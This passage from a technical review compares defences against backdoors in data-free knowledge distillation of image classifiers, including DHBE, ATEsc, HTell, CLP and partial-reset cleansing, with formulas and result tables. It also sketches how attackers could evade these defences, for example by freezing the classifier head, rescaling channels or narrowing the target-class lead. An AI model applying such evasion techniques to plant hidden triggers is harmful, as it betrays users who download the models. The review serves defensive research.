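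Their experiment did not include ordinary poisoned teachers, and no other group appears to have replicated ABD's successes on those. No one has reported testing ABD on teachers built with BackWeak or DAR, either.

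## Defences that limit patch sensitivity or filter synthetic samples

ABD identifies suspect images by shuffling the teacher's channels, which works only if a shuffle happens to separate triggered images from clean ones. DHBE (Data-free Holistic Backdoor Erasing) instead assumes that a trigger is a small patch with a large effect, and trains the student to ignore every such patch. ATEsc (Adversarial Trap Escaping) assumes that the teacher's prediction for a triggered image is unusually hard to change, and keeps the student from learning from such images.

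### Repairing a model by distilling it

*DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses data-free distillation to repair a model instead of shrinking it. The user has no images from the task and a model that is probably backdoored. The student starts with the teacher's architecture and weights, including the backdoor, so training has to remove the backdoor and keep everything else.

A sample generator $G$ turns random vectors $z$ into images on which teacher and student disagree. DHBE measures the disagreement by the absolute differences between their logits, not by the KL divergence:

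$$D(T,S;G) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\|T(G(z)) - S(G(z))\|_1\big]$$

A student trained only to lower this loss copies the backdoor along with the teacher's other behaviour. When Yan and colleagues trained students this way with a large number of triggers, the student's ASR averaged 50% and reached 98%. They saw similar results with images recovered by model inversion. This supports Hong and colleagues' finding that backdoors pass through data-free distillation. But if these students also started from the teacher's weights, the figures measure how often a backdoor survives in a copy of the teacher, not how often it reaches a new network.

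DHBE therefore adds a second generator, $G_p$, which makes small colour patches. The program pastes each patch onto a generated image at a random position and measures how much the student's logits change:

$$R(S;G,G_p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G,\,z}\big[\|S(x) - S(x+G_p(z))\|_1\big]$$

Here $x + G_p(z)$ is the image with the patch added. Training adjusts the patch generator's weights to raise $R$, which moves its output towards the patch that affects the student most, and adjusts the student's weights to lower $R$. Yan and colleagues call this adversarial backdoor regularisation. It does not require knowing the trigger or the target class.

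The two losses combine into one objective, with a weight $\lambda$ that Yan and colleagues set to 0.1:

$$\max_{G,\,G_p}\;\min_S\; D(T,S;G) + \lambda R(S;G,G_p)$$

Suppose the teacher's logits for a generated image are 2, 5 and 1, and the student's are 2, 3 and 1. The disagreement is 2. If a patch changes the student's logits to 1, 6 and 1, the total change is 1 + 3 = 4. With that change weighted by 0.1, the student's total loss is 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4.

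Each round of training has four steps:

1. Generate 128 images and 128 patches, and paste one patch onto each image.
2. Adjust the student to lower $D + \lambda R$. Do steps 1 and 2 three times.
3. Adjust the sample generator once to raise $D$ on new images.
4. Adjust the patch generator once to raise $R$ on new images and patches.

The sample generator never receives a reward for $R$, although the combined formula might suggest otherwise. The full run of 15,000 rounds took about six hours on one consumer graphics card for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

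#### A tug-of-war over triggered images

The two losses conflict on an image that contains the trigger. The distillation loss falls when the student copies the teacher's backdoored prediction, while the regularisation loss falls when the student predicts as if the trigger were absent.

A single logit shows which of them prevails. Let the logit be $c$ on the clean image and $t$ in the teacher once the trigger is present. Suppose the sample generator produces such triggered images with frequency $f$, and the patch generator produces the trigger with frequency $g$. If the student's answer on the clean image stays fixed, its loss for a triggered logit of $s$ is

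$$f\,|t-s| + \lambda g\,|c-s|$$

The loss is lowest at $s = c$ if $\lambda g$ is larger than $f$, and at $s = t$ if it is smaller. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the patch generator therefore has to produce the trigger more than ten times as often as the sample generator does to remove the backdoor. For $c = 0$, $t = 10$, $g = 0.5$ and $f = 0.01$, the loss is 0.1 if the student ignores the trigger and 0.5 if it responds to it, so the backdoor disappears. If $f$ rises to 0.1, the loss from ignoring the trigger rises to 1.0 and the backdoor stays.

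If a student ignores the trigger, its outputs differ from the teacher's on triggered images, so training pushes the sample generator to make more of them, while the patch generator shifts to other patches. The formulas do not guarantee that the backdoor stays out of the student, so the evidence for DHBE comes from the experiments.

### Results on patch triggers

Yan and colleagues poisoned ResNet-18 classifiers with square patches, using BadNets, the Trojan attack and a clean-label attack. In the Trojan attack, the attacker designs a patch that strongly activates ten chosen neurons, then retrains the last layer to connect those neurons to the target class. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent, before and after the repair. Mini-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the VGGFace2 models recognise 100 people.

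| Dataset and attack | 3 × 3 patch | 5 × 5 patch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 95.0 / 100 → 94.5 / 0.1 | 95.1 / 100 → 94.2 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 95.0 / 93.5 → 94.1 / 1.2 | 95.3 / 100 → 94.5 / 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 95.0 / 89.9 → 94.4 / 2.9 | 94.9 / 99.9 → 94.6 / 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 77.3 / 100 → 76.1 / 0.7 | 77.3 / 99.8 → 75.2 / 2.6 |
| Mini-ImageNet, BadNets | 68.6 / 98.6 → 66.6 / 1.2 | 68.5 / 99.2 → 64.3 / 2.6 |
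| VGGFace2, BadNets | 96.9 / 100 → 96.3 / 6.5 | 96.8 / 100 → 95.8 / 0.0 |

In all nine CIFAR-10 tests, some of which used 2 × 2 patches, DHBE lowered accuracy by less than one point and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 4.5% or less. Accuracy fell more on harder datasets, by up to 4.2 points on Mini-ImageNet. These ASRs count only images outside the target class that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, so a model without a backdoor should have an ASR close to zero.

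The results did not depend much on the target class or the network. When each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes was the target of a 3 × 3 BadNets patch, ASR after the repair was at most 2.7%. For a ResNet-34 and two WideResNets, ASR fell to 1.4% or less, and accuracy dropped by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

On the CIFAR-10 models, Yan and colleagues gave each of four standard repair methods 2,000 clean images, but the methods still reduced accuracy by three to five points on average. A fifth method, Generative Distribution Modeling, left a lower average attack success rate than DHBE (0.3% against 1.6%) at almost the same accuracy, but it used 1,000 clean images and knowledge of the target class.

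DHBE's accuracy cannot be compared directly with that of ABD's students, whose accuracy was mostly between 68% and 83%, because ABD trains a small network from scratch, while DHBE starts with the finished teacher and returns a network of the same size. Someone who wants a smaller model would have to distil the repaired one or train a small student with the patch loss from the beginning, and Yan and colleagues tested neither.

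#### Tuning without data

A defence for data-free users has to tolerate poorly chosen settings, and DHBE does this well. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and learning rates from 0.01 to 0.2 gave similar results, and the same settings worked on all four datasets. DHBE also works when the real patch is larger or smaller than the generated ones. With a 7 × 7 patch generator, it removed the backdoor for every patch size tested, and accuracy fell by about one point.

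With $\lambda = 0$, DHBE still reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8.9%. Yan and colleagues explain that the patched images still pass through the student during training and change the running averages in its batch-normalisation layers, which weakens the response to the trigger. Part of the repair may therefore come from this side effect of training rather than from the loss. The released DHBE code also includes a total-variation term, with a weight of 0.0001, that the published objective omits.

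### Stamping the trigger nine times

A repaired model may still respond weakly to a trigger even when a single copy no longer changes its prediction. Yan and colleagues tested this by pasting the BadNets patch into all four corners of an image, and then into the centre and along the four edges as well. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over three patch sizes. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model not to respond to it.

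| Repair method | One copy | Four copies | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 2.2 | 31.1 | 60.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | 8.7 | 39.4 | 72.1 |
| Generative Distribution Modeling | 0.4 | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| DHBE | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning seemed to remove the backdoor, but an attacker could restore much of it by repeating the patch. In the worst case for fine-tuning, a 2 × 2 patch, the ASR rose from 2.6% to 93.1%. DHBE's highest ASR with nine copies of the patch was 1.9%. The inner layers of its models also responded less to the trigger than those of the other repaired models, so DHBE had not merely hidden the backdoor by changing the last layer.

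This result makes a low ASR with a single copy of the trigger less reassuring in general. ABD often left an ASR above 10% with one copy, and no one appears to have tested its students with several copies.

### Are triggers always small?

DHBE assumes that a trigger changes an image much less than a real change of class would. Yan and colleagues measure the trigger's change by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. They measure the difference between two classes by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average change that would turn one class's images into the other's.

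On CIFAR-10, the closest classes are cats and dogs, at an estimated distance of 283, while the average pair is 870 apart. A 5 × 5 colour patch has 75 values and can change the image by at most 75. To match the distance between cats and dogs, a patch would have to be about 10 × 10, which could change the image by up to 300 but would cover a tenth of it. The assumption is weaker where classes look alike, as in face recognition. DHBE still worked on the 100 faces, though its highest ASR in the main tests, 6.5%, was on this dataset.

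The assumption that every trigger is far smaller than a change of class fits image-wide triggers less well. A Blend trigger at an opacity of 0.1 can change the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 307 in total, more than the distance between cats and dogs. For a Sig wave with an amplitude of 20 grey levels out of 255, the formula in the paper gives an upper limit of about 170. Typical changes are smaller, but these limits do not support the assumption.

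The theory covers all changes with a small L1 norm, but the training uses only patches and so misses some faint triggers. Hiding a message in the two lowest bits of every pixel value changes the image by at most 36 in L1 norm, less than half of what a 5 × 5 patch is allowed. The patch generator cannot produce such a trigger because it can only change 25 neighbouring pixels.

Resistance to patches gives some protection against a larger trigger, though not much. An image-wide trigger $\delta$ can be cut into 49 tiles of 5 × 5 pixels or smaller. Let $x_i$ be the image after the first $i$ tiles, so that $x_0 = x$ and $x_{49} = x+\delta$. Then

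$$\|S(x)-S(x+\delta)\|_1 \le \sum_{i=1}^{49}\|S(x_{i-1})-S(x_i)\|_1$$

If no tile changes the logits by more than 0.2 in total, the whole trigger cannot change them by more than 9.8, but a change that large would still alter most predictions. The bound also holds only if every tile stays within the 0.2 limit on every partly triggered image, which training the student on generated images does not ensure.

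The paper's appendix describes extending the generator to 32 × 32 patterns, which cover the whole image. To stay within the 5 × 5 patch's total change of 75, this generator could change pixels by an average of only about 2.4% of their range, which is too faint to reproduce many Blend triggers. A higher limit would start to train the student to ignore real differences between classes. Yan and colleagues report no test on Blend, Sig or any other image-wide trigger, and their conclusion claims success only against patches. The search would also not cover Frequency DAR's image-wide trigger.

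### Non-transferable teachers

ATEsc addresses teachers that can pass on even faint triggers such as Sig. These teachers are trained with non-transferable learning. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as a way to protect a model as intellectual property. The owner trains the model to work on authorised images and fail on unauthorised ones, such as photographs from a different source.

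Hong, Chen and colleagues write the training loss in three parts:

$$L = L_{id} - \min(1,\;\alpha\, L_{out}\, L_{feat}) + \lambda_{cls}\, L_{cls}$$

$L_{id}$ is the ordinary classification loss on in-distribution images. $L_{out}$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's outputs on the chosen OOD images and on the in-distribution ones. $L_{feat}$ measures the distance between the two groups in the teacher's internal features, using the maximum mean discrepancy. Because of the minus sign, training increases both differences until $\alpha L_{out} L_{feat}$ reaches 1, when the term has no further effect. $L_{cls}$ is the cross-entropy loss for classifying every OOD image as one preset class.

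The OOD domain can consist of clean images with a trigger added, in which case the preset class is the target class. Without the middle term, the loss is the same as for an ordinary backdoor. The middle term moves triggered images into their own cluster, far from all the clean ones.

#### The OOD trap

A user who distils such a teacher without data wants only its in-distribution knowledge. Hong, Chen and colleagues found that the student learns the out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour instead, and is often much less accurate than a student distilled from a normal teacher. They call this the OOD trap effect and trace it to two parts of the generator's loss.

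The batch-normalisation loss pulls the generated images towards everything the teacher trained on. The earlier example used a channel with a mean activation of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, and a variance of 1 in each group. When 10% of the training images carried the trigger, a clean-looking batch added 2.75 to the loss. In a non-transferable teacher, half of the training images carry it. The stored mean is then 2.5 and the stored variance 7.25, so the same batch adds 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75, and the pull towards triggered images is more than three times as strong.

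The disagreement loss then favours the OOD part of this mixture, for the reason that Hong and colleagues gave for ordinary triggers. A student that has learned only the clean task disagrees with the teacher mostly on OOD images:

$$D_{KL}\big(S(x_{id})\,\|\,T(x_{id})\big) < D_{KL}\big(S(x_{ood})\,\|\,T(x_{ood})\big)$$

An ordinary backdoor also creates such a gap, but here the attacker has deliberately widened it.

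The student's clean accuracy falls because the generated images mix both domains. The teacher can produce very different outputs for two images with nearly the same ordinary content if one also contains traces of the OOD domain. Training then pushes the student's weights in conflicting directions.

Disagreement alone can severely reduce the student's accuracy. In one version of their three-class toy task, Hong, Chen and colleagues used a teacher without batch-normalisation layers, so the generator had no stored statistics to match. In the worst runs, the student assigned every point to the same class and scored 34.8%. A student of an ordinary backdoored teacher reached 99.7% on the clean task.

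Non-transferable teachers might also defeat DHBE. In the single-logit example above, the backdoor remains if the sample generator produces triggered images often enough, and these teachers push the generator towards such images. No known experiment has tested DHBE against them.

### Sorting images by how easily they flip

ATEsc sorts the generator's images before the student learns from them, without changing the generator. It sorts them by how robust the teacher's predictions are to adversarial perturbations. Clean images of different classes lie close to the teacher's decision boundaries, so a tiny change often flips their predicted class. The OOD images all belong to one class and lie in a distant cluster, so the same change rarely flips theirs.

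To test an image, ATEsc runs an attack called projected gradient descent. It starts from the image $x$ with the teacher's predicted class $\tilde{y}$ and repeats the step

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\hat{x} + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\hat{x}}\, L_{CE}(T(\hat{x}),\tilde{y}))\big)$$

Each step changes every pixel value by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that makes $\tilde{y}$ less likely. $\Pi_\epsilon$ then brings the result back within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original image. If the teacher's prediction has changed after the last step, the image goes into the fragile group $G_f$. Otherwise it goes into the robust group $G_r$.

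A linear teacher shows what the test measures. Let $m$ be the lead of the top class's logit over the runner-up's, and let $w$ be the gradient of this lead with respect to the pixels. An attack that changes each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and the prediction flips if $m$ is smaller than that. If $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = 6$, the attack can flip the prediction for an image with a lead of 4 but not for one with a lead of 15.

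The student learns from the fragile images in the usual way and moves away from the teacher on the robust ones:

$$L_{ATEsc} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in G_f}\big[D_{KL}(S(x)\,\|\,T(x))\big] - \min\big(1,\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in G_r}[D_{KL}(S(x)\,\|\,T(x))]\big)$$

Hong, Chen and colleagues call the first part calibrated distillation and the second part the forgetting term. The cap at 1 keeps the student's disagreement with the teacher from growing without limit.

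In plots of the teacher's features, the fragile images mostly overlapped with real in-distribution images and the robust ones with real OOD images. Replacing the attack's repeated steps with a single larger one, which takes less computing, generally made no significant difference to the students.

### Three kinds of OOD domain

#### Other image collections

In the first kind of test, the OOD images show the same classes as the normal ones but look different. MNIST-M, for example, has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and STL10 has photographs of objects much like those in CIFAR-10. In the second kind, the OOD images show other classes, such as digits for a teacher trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives results in per cent for NAYER, one of the three distillation methods in the study.

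| In-distribution → OOD, student | Measure | No defence | Filter only | Full ATEsc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST-M, VGG-11 | Clean accuracy | 7.2 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| | Correct on OOD images | 10.6 | 29.7 | 33.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL10, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | 48.7 | 64.4 | 52.7 |
| | Correct on OOD images | 10.4 | 40.2 | 39.2 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | Clean accuracy | 6.4 | 91.2 | 89.2 |
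| | OOD images given the preset class | 100 | 67.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 → digits, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | 49.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| | OOD images given the preset class | 97.9 | 6.3 | 3.6 |

Most of the improvement here came from the filter. On SVHN, it brought students that had learned nothing to within five points of their teachers' accuracy. CIFAR-10 students improved but stayed far below their teachers' 91%. A student distilled from the STL10 teacher on real CIFAR-10 images reached 80.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.1% on the STL10 images, so the teacher still had the knowledge that the data-free student failed to acquire.

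ATEsc did not work with every distillation method. When DFQ distilled the VGG teacher with SVHN as its normal domain and CIFAR-10 as its OOD domain, the student assigned 100% of the OOD images to the preset class and had a clean accuracy of 88% to 89%, with or without the defence.

#### Triggered images

The backdoor tests used CIFAR-10 with four triggers. The teachers had clean accuracies of about 90% and ASRs of 98% to 100%. Each cell gives the student's clean accuracy, then its ASR, in per cent. The BadNets students are VGG-11 networks and the others are ResNet-18s.

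| Trigger | Distillation | No defence | Filter only | Full ATEsc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (square) | DFQ | 67.6 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 96.6 | 66.6 / 2.9 |
| | CMI | 10.0 / 100 | 76.3 / 96.5 | 68.5 / 3.6 |
| | NAYER | 10.0 / 100 | 80.8 / 97.5 | 68.9 / 34.6 |
| BadNets (grid) | DFQ | 72.3 / 100 | 75.2 / 100 | 62.1 / 11.4 |
| | CMI | 10.0 / 100 | 74.1 / 100 | 62.8 / 2.2 |
| | NAYER | 10.0 / 100 | 74.3 / 100 | 77.8 / 68.5 |
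| Blend | DFQ | 52.1 / 99.9 | 52.2 / 99.9 | 57.0 / 43.1 |
| | CMI | 50.5 / 99.9 | 68.3 / 48.0 | 59.7 / 19.0 |
| | NAYER | 70.6 / 100 | 79.0 / 99.2 | 67.0 / 10.2 |
| Sig | DFQ | 62.5 / 99.9 | 68.2 / 100 | 65.8 / 65.5 |
| | CMI | 46.0 / 100 | 67.1 / 100 | 46.9 / 32.2 |
| | NAYER | 65.8 / 100 | 70.1 / 100 | 55.8 / 56.2 |

The filter alone raised clean accuracy but left the ASR above 96% in eleven of the twelve cases. This made matters worse in practice, because several previously useless students became accurate and still contained the backdoor. Only the forgetting term reduced the ASR much, and it usually reversed some of the filter's accuracy gains.

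Hong, Chen and colleagues explain that some images contain a weak version of the trigger. Such an image may be fragile enough to pass the filter but still shift the teacher's probabilities towards the target class. They compare this to a known poisoning attack in which the attacker trains a model on weakened triggers and uses the full-strength trigger only later.

Across the twelve cases, students trained with full ATEsc averaged about 63% clean accuracy and about 29% ASR. This is better than ABD, which left the ASR at 98% or more for Blend and Sig with the same teachers and CMI, but the students are still not safe. Sig was the hardest trigger to suppress and still worked on between a third and two-thirds of the images.

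ASR also varied widely between runs. For BadNets (grid) with NAYER, the mean was 68.5% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, so the backdoor transferred almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others. The same is true of the square trigger with NAYER and of Blend with DFQ. A user who trains one student and does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the backdoor transferred.

### When the robustness gap may fail

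ATEsc works only if triggered images are clearly more robust than clean ones, and the middle term in the teacher's training loss helps create that difference. Hong, Chen and colleagues compared teachers trained with and without this term. A normal teacher was fragile on both domains. A teacher trained like an ordinary backdoored model was more robust on OOD images, because it assigned them all to one class and no decision boundary ran between them. The full non-transferable loss widened the gap further.

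The filter might therefore work on ordinary poisoned teachers too, but with less room for error. Hong, Chen and colleagues measured the robustness of such teachers on real images but did not report results for students distilled from them with ATEsc. By contrast, ABD succeeded on ordinary backdoors and failed on non-transferable ones, and users do not know which kind of teacher they have downloaded.

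The limit $\epsilon$ also affects the sorting. If it is too small, even clean-looking images survive the attack and the two groups overlap. In the STL10 test with DFQ, lowering $\epsilon$ sharply reduced the student's accuracy on OOD images, and in the digits test, raising it generally gave better protection. DFQ was also sensitive to the weight $\lambda$ of the forgetting term, while NAYER tolerated a wider range of values. The data-free user has no way to tune $\epsilon$ or $\lambda$.

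An attacker who expects the filter could try to make triggered and clean images harder for it to tell apart. The attacker could train the teacher to give the target class only a narrow lead on triggered images. In the linear example, a lead of 4 would put a triggered image in the fragile group, and the student would learn from it. The attacker could also use adversarial training to make the teacher robust on clean images. ATEsc would then discard useful images and push the student away from correct answers. No known study has tested either attack.

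A clean teacher could also cause that second problem. It too is robust on some images, for instance when it is very confident, and the forgetting term would push the student away from it on those images. Hong, Chen and colleagues report no results with a clean teacher, so it is unknown how much ATEsc would harm a student whose teacher was never poisoned.

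## Cleaning the teacher first, or using a few real images

ABD, DHBE and ATEsc all work during distillation, while the backdoor is still in the teacher. Before distillation, a user can also test the teacher and reject it if it seems poisoned, or remove the backdoor. Users who have some images, even unlabelled or unrelated ones, have further options.

### Testing a teacher without data

ABD lowers accuracy by about six points on average, even when there is no backdoor to remove, so it would help to know whether the teacher is poisoned. Hong and colleagues suggested that users without data need a detector that requires none. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) present such a detector, HTell, in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*.

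An image classifier has a backbone, which turns the image into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into logits. HTell feeds random features straight into the head. If the head is a single linear layer, the logit of class $i$ is

$$z_i = w_i^{\top}h + b_i$$

where $h$ is the list of features, $w_i$ the weights for that class and $b_i$ a constant. A backdoor has to make the target class win whatever else the image contains. Training can achieve this by enlarging the target's weights or its constant, and the target class then also tends to win on random features.

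Suppose a head has four features, each between 0 and 1 and averaging 0.5 in the random probes. If the weights of every class add up to 2, each class has an average logit of 1. If the attacker's training then adds 1 to two of the target class's weights, the target's average logit rises to 2, and it is the top prediction on far more of the random probes than the other classes are.

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 poisoned models and 700 clean ones, covering 21 kinds of attack and 14 architectures, including vision transformers. It detected 99.0% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones. Checking a model took about 13 milliseconds. Many earlier data-free detectors run a separate optimisation for each class, and one, BARBIE, needed more than five hours for a model with 200 classes.

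When poisoned models are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. If 100 of 10,000 teachers in a repository were poisoned, HTell would flag about 99 of them along with about 209 clean ones, so about two thirds of the flagged teachers would be clean. This matters mainly to users who need a particular model, since others can download a different teacher.

HTell also works only if the attacker has changed the head. An attacker could train a clean classifier, freeze its head and plant the backdoor by changing only the backbone. The head would then respond to random features exactly as it did before the attack, so HTell would not detect the backdoor.

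### Pruning the most sensitive channels

A user who wants to keep a suspect teacher can try to remove its backdoor. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduces channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), which deletes channels that could react too strongly to a small change in the image. CLP uses only the teacher's weights and needs no images or training.

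The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. A small trigger that causes a large change in some channel is only possible if that channel has a large constant.

Computing the exact constant of a deep network is hard, but an upper bound is easy. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, the bound is

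$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{Lip} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}$ maps the image to the channel, $w_k^{(l)}$ contains the channel's own weights, and $W^{(i)}$ is the weight matrix of an earlier layer. The spectral norm $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. The activation function, ReLU, adds no factor because it never enlarges a difference. If two earlier layers have spectral norms of 2 and 1.5 and the channel's weights have a norm of 3, the bound is 9, so a change of size 0.1 in the image can change the channel by at most 0.9.

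All the channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so CLP can rank them by their own weights alone. The procedure has three steps:

1. Merge each convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it, since together they form one linear operation.
2. Reshape each channel's weights into a matrix and compute its spectral norm.
3. In every layer, set a channel's weights to zero if its norm is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean.

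Suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 63 have a norm of 1 and one has a norm of 4. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so with $u = 3$ the threshold is about 2.16 and CLP deletes the channel with norm 4.

Zheng and colleagues first checked whether the bound identifies the channels most sensitive to the trigger. In a ResNet-18 poisoned with BadNets, they measured how much each channel's activation changed when they added the trigger to test images. The channels with the largest changes mostly had unusually high bounds. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot repeat this measurement, but can compute the bound.

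They then applied CLP to ResNet-18 models poisoned with seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The average ASR fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy fell by one point. CLP was least effective against an attack that computes a different trigger for each image, which still had an ASR of 9.9% on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Pruning took about three seconds on an ordinary processor. By comparison, fine-tuning on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images left an average ASR of 36.1%.

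#### Which defence came first?

Zheng and colleagues call CLP the first productive data-free backdoor defence, as far as they know. CLP appeared a year before DHBE, so DHBE was not the first method to remove a backdoor without data. DHBE added removal through data-free distillation, with a search for patches that affect the student.

Hong and colleagues make the narrower claim that ABD is the first plug-in defence for data-free distillation methods. This is consistent with CLP, which repairs a finished model and does not change how a student learns. But a user could have pruned the teacher with CLP before running ZSKT or CMI, so a data-free defence was already available.

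No known study has used data-free distillation with a teacher repaired by CLP. The combination looks promising because a channel set to zero gives the same output for every image, so it can no longer steer a generator towards the trigger. But a teacher with a low ASR may still respond to the trigger, as the tests with several copies of a patch showed for other repair methods.

#### When the outliers disappear

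CLP's only setting, $u$, is hard to choose without data. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4 for most networks, but they used 5 on Tiny ImageNet, and the best value for a VGG-16 was about 9. If $u$ is too low, CLP removes useful channels.

CLP can also miss a backdoor that uses too many channels, just as ABD's selection test can miss one that affects too many images. If the backdoor's channels all share one high norm and the other channels share a lower one, CLP finds the backdoor's channels at $u = 3$ only if they make up less than 10% of the layer. At $u = 5$ the limit is 3.8%, or at most two channels in a layer of 64.

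An attacker could hide even a single channel. In a ReLU network, dividing a channel's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten cuts its norm to a tenth without changing any prediction. This raises norms in the next layer, but if many channels there take input from the altered one, none has to stand out.

These experiments used only convolutional networks, so Wei and colleagues' doubts about data-free removal on other model types still apply. CLP may also have trouble with teachers like DAR's, whose backdoor channels help classify clean images.

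### Distilling into a partly reset copy

A user with some unlabelled images can clean the teacher by distillation. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses a copy of the suspect teacher as the student, after replacing some of its weights with random values. The student is then trained on clean images to match the teacher's soft labels, with the usual KL divergence as the loss.

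The reset is essential because an exact copy of the teacher already matches it on every image, so the distillation loss is zero and training changes nothing. Resetting some weights damages both the backdoor and the normal behaviour, and distillation on images without the trigger should repair only the normal behaviour.

Pang and colleagues reset more weights in the later layers because resetting the early ones destroys basic visual features that are hard to relearn. In a ResNet-18, the share of weights they reset rises from 1% in the first layer to 27% in the last two blocks. On CIFAR-10, this scheme gave 91.6% accuracy, a uniform reset gave 91.4%, and resetting more weights in the early layers gave 86.3%.

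They tested the method on six attacks, training 14 poisoned models for each. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, after cleaning CIFAR-10 models with different images. The input-aware attack computes a new trigger for each image. Tiny-ImageNet++ is a more varied set of 20,000 images from 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Images used for cleaning | BadNets | Blend | Input-aware | Clean-label | Sig | WaNet | Mean clean accuracy |
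|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 99.9 | 100 | 91.4 | 99.6 | 95.1 | 97.2 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 91.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.5 | 61.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 91.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet++ | 3.0 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 17.8 | 22.6 | 92.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 11.3 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 83.9 | 82.6 |

With 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the method greatly weakened every backdoor and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Unrelated images also worked in most cases, but the Blend backdoor survived cleaning with Tiny ImageNet, and WaNet survived cleaning with traffic signs. Pang and colleagues' results therefore do not support their suggestion that users could clean a model with any images they collect, because a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which images to avoid.

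The method returns a model the same size as the teacher. Someone who wants a smaller one must distil again, and a second round on surrogate data could pass on whatever remains of the backdoor.

### Why unrelated images gave opposite results

Hong and colleagues also distilled on unrelated images, and their students acquired the backdoor almost completely. The two experiments differ in several ways.

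| | Pang and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | Hong and colleagues, single image |
|---|---|---|
| Student | ResNet-18 with most of the teacher's weights | WRN-16-1, smaller than its teacher |
| Images | 2,500 varied photographs | 10,000 patches of one photograph |
| Changes to the images | Cropping and flipping | Rotating, shearing, recolouring and mixing |
| Training | 100 epochs | 500 epochs |
| ASR, small corner pattern | 4.5% | 99.6% |
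| ASR, noise-like pattern over the image | 61.8% | 100% |

The two studies' results for noise-like triggers do not conflict much. Pang and colleagues used random noise as their Blend trigger, similar to the Trojan watermark in the other study, and over half of their triggered images were still classified as the target class. The studies disagree mainly about small patches. The type of trigger is unlikely to explain this, because both used BadNets patterns in the corner of the image.

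The choice of images clearly matters. When Pang and colleagues switched from Tiny ImageNet to traffic signs, WaNet's ASR rose from 7.6% to 83.9% and Blend's fell from 61.8% to 6.7%. They used the same attacks and prepared the student the same way, so the images must have caused the change. They suspect that the simple outlines of traffic signs produce the same response as WaNet's warping, and that some web photographs contain faint noise similar to other triggers. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' idea that unrelated images can partly resemble a trigger.

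Variety also seems to help. When Pang and colleagues took 2,000 images from different numbers of ImageNet classes, the ASR tended to fall as the number of classes rose. Patches of one photograph are at the opposite extreme because they repeat the same textures thousands of times. If one of these textures resembles the trigger, the student will train on it often.

The changes made to the patches could strengthen that effect. Hong and colleagues used Asano and Saeed's published code, which includes CutMix. CutMix pasting can leave a small block with sharp edges, a little like a BadNets patch, whereas cropping and flipping add no new edges. But Hong and colleagues thought augmented photographs were more likely to resemble the watermark than the BadNets grid. Neither study repeated its experiment with the other's changes.

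The student's starting point may explain much of the gap for small patches. The partly reset copy still has most of the teacher's normal behaviour, so brief training can restore the rest. A new student has to learn everything from the teacher's outputs on strange images, including outputs that contain traces of the backdoor. If each epoch covered the whole set, the students trained on patches also processed twenty times as many images, counting repeats.

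Because the student starts from the teacher's weights, the backdoor behind Blend's 61.8% ASR may have survived in the copied weights without passing through the soft labels. Using only the teacher's top class as the label did not help, as the ASR was then 69.5%. But the ASR for Blend, Sig and WaNet rose when Pang and colleagues used more Tiny ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet++ images. More training on clean images should have weakened a backdoor that had only survived the reset, so the images probably reinforced it.

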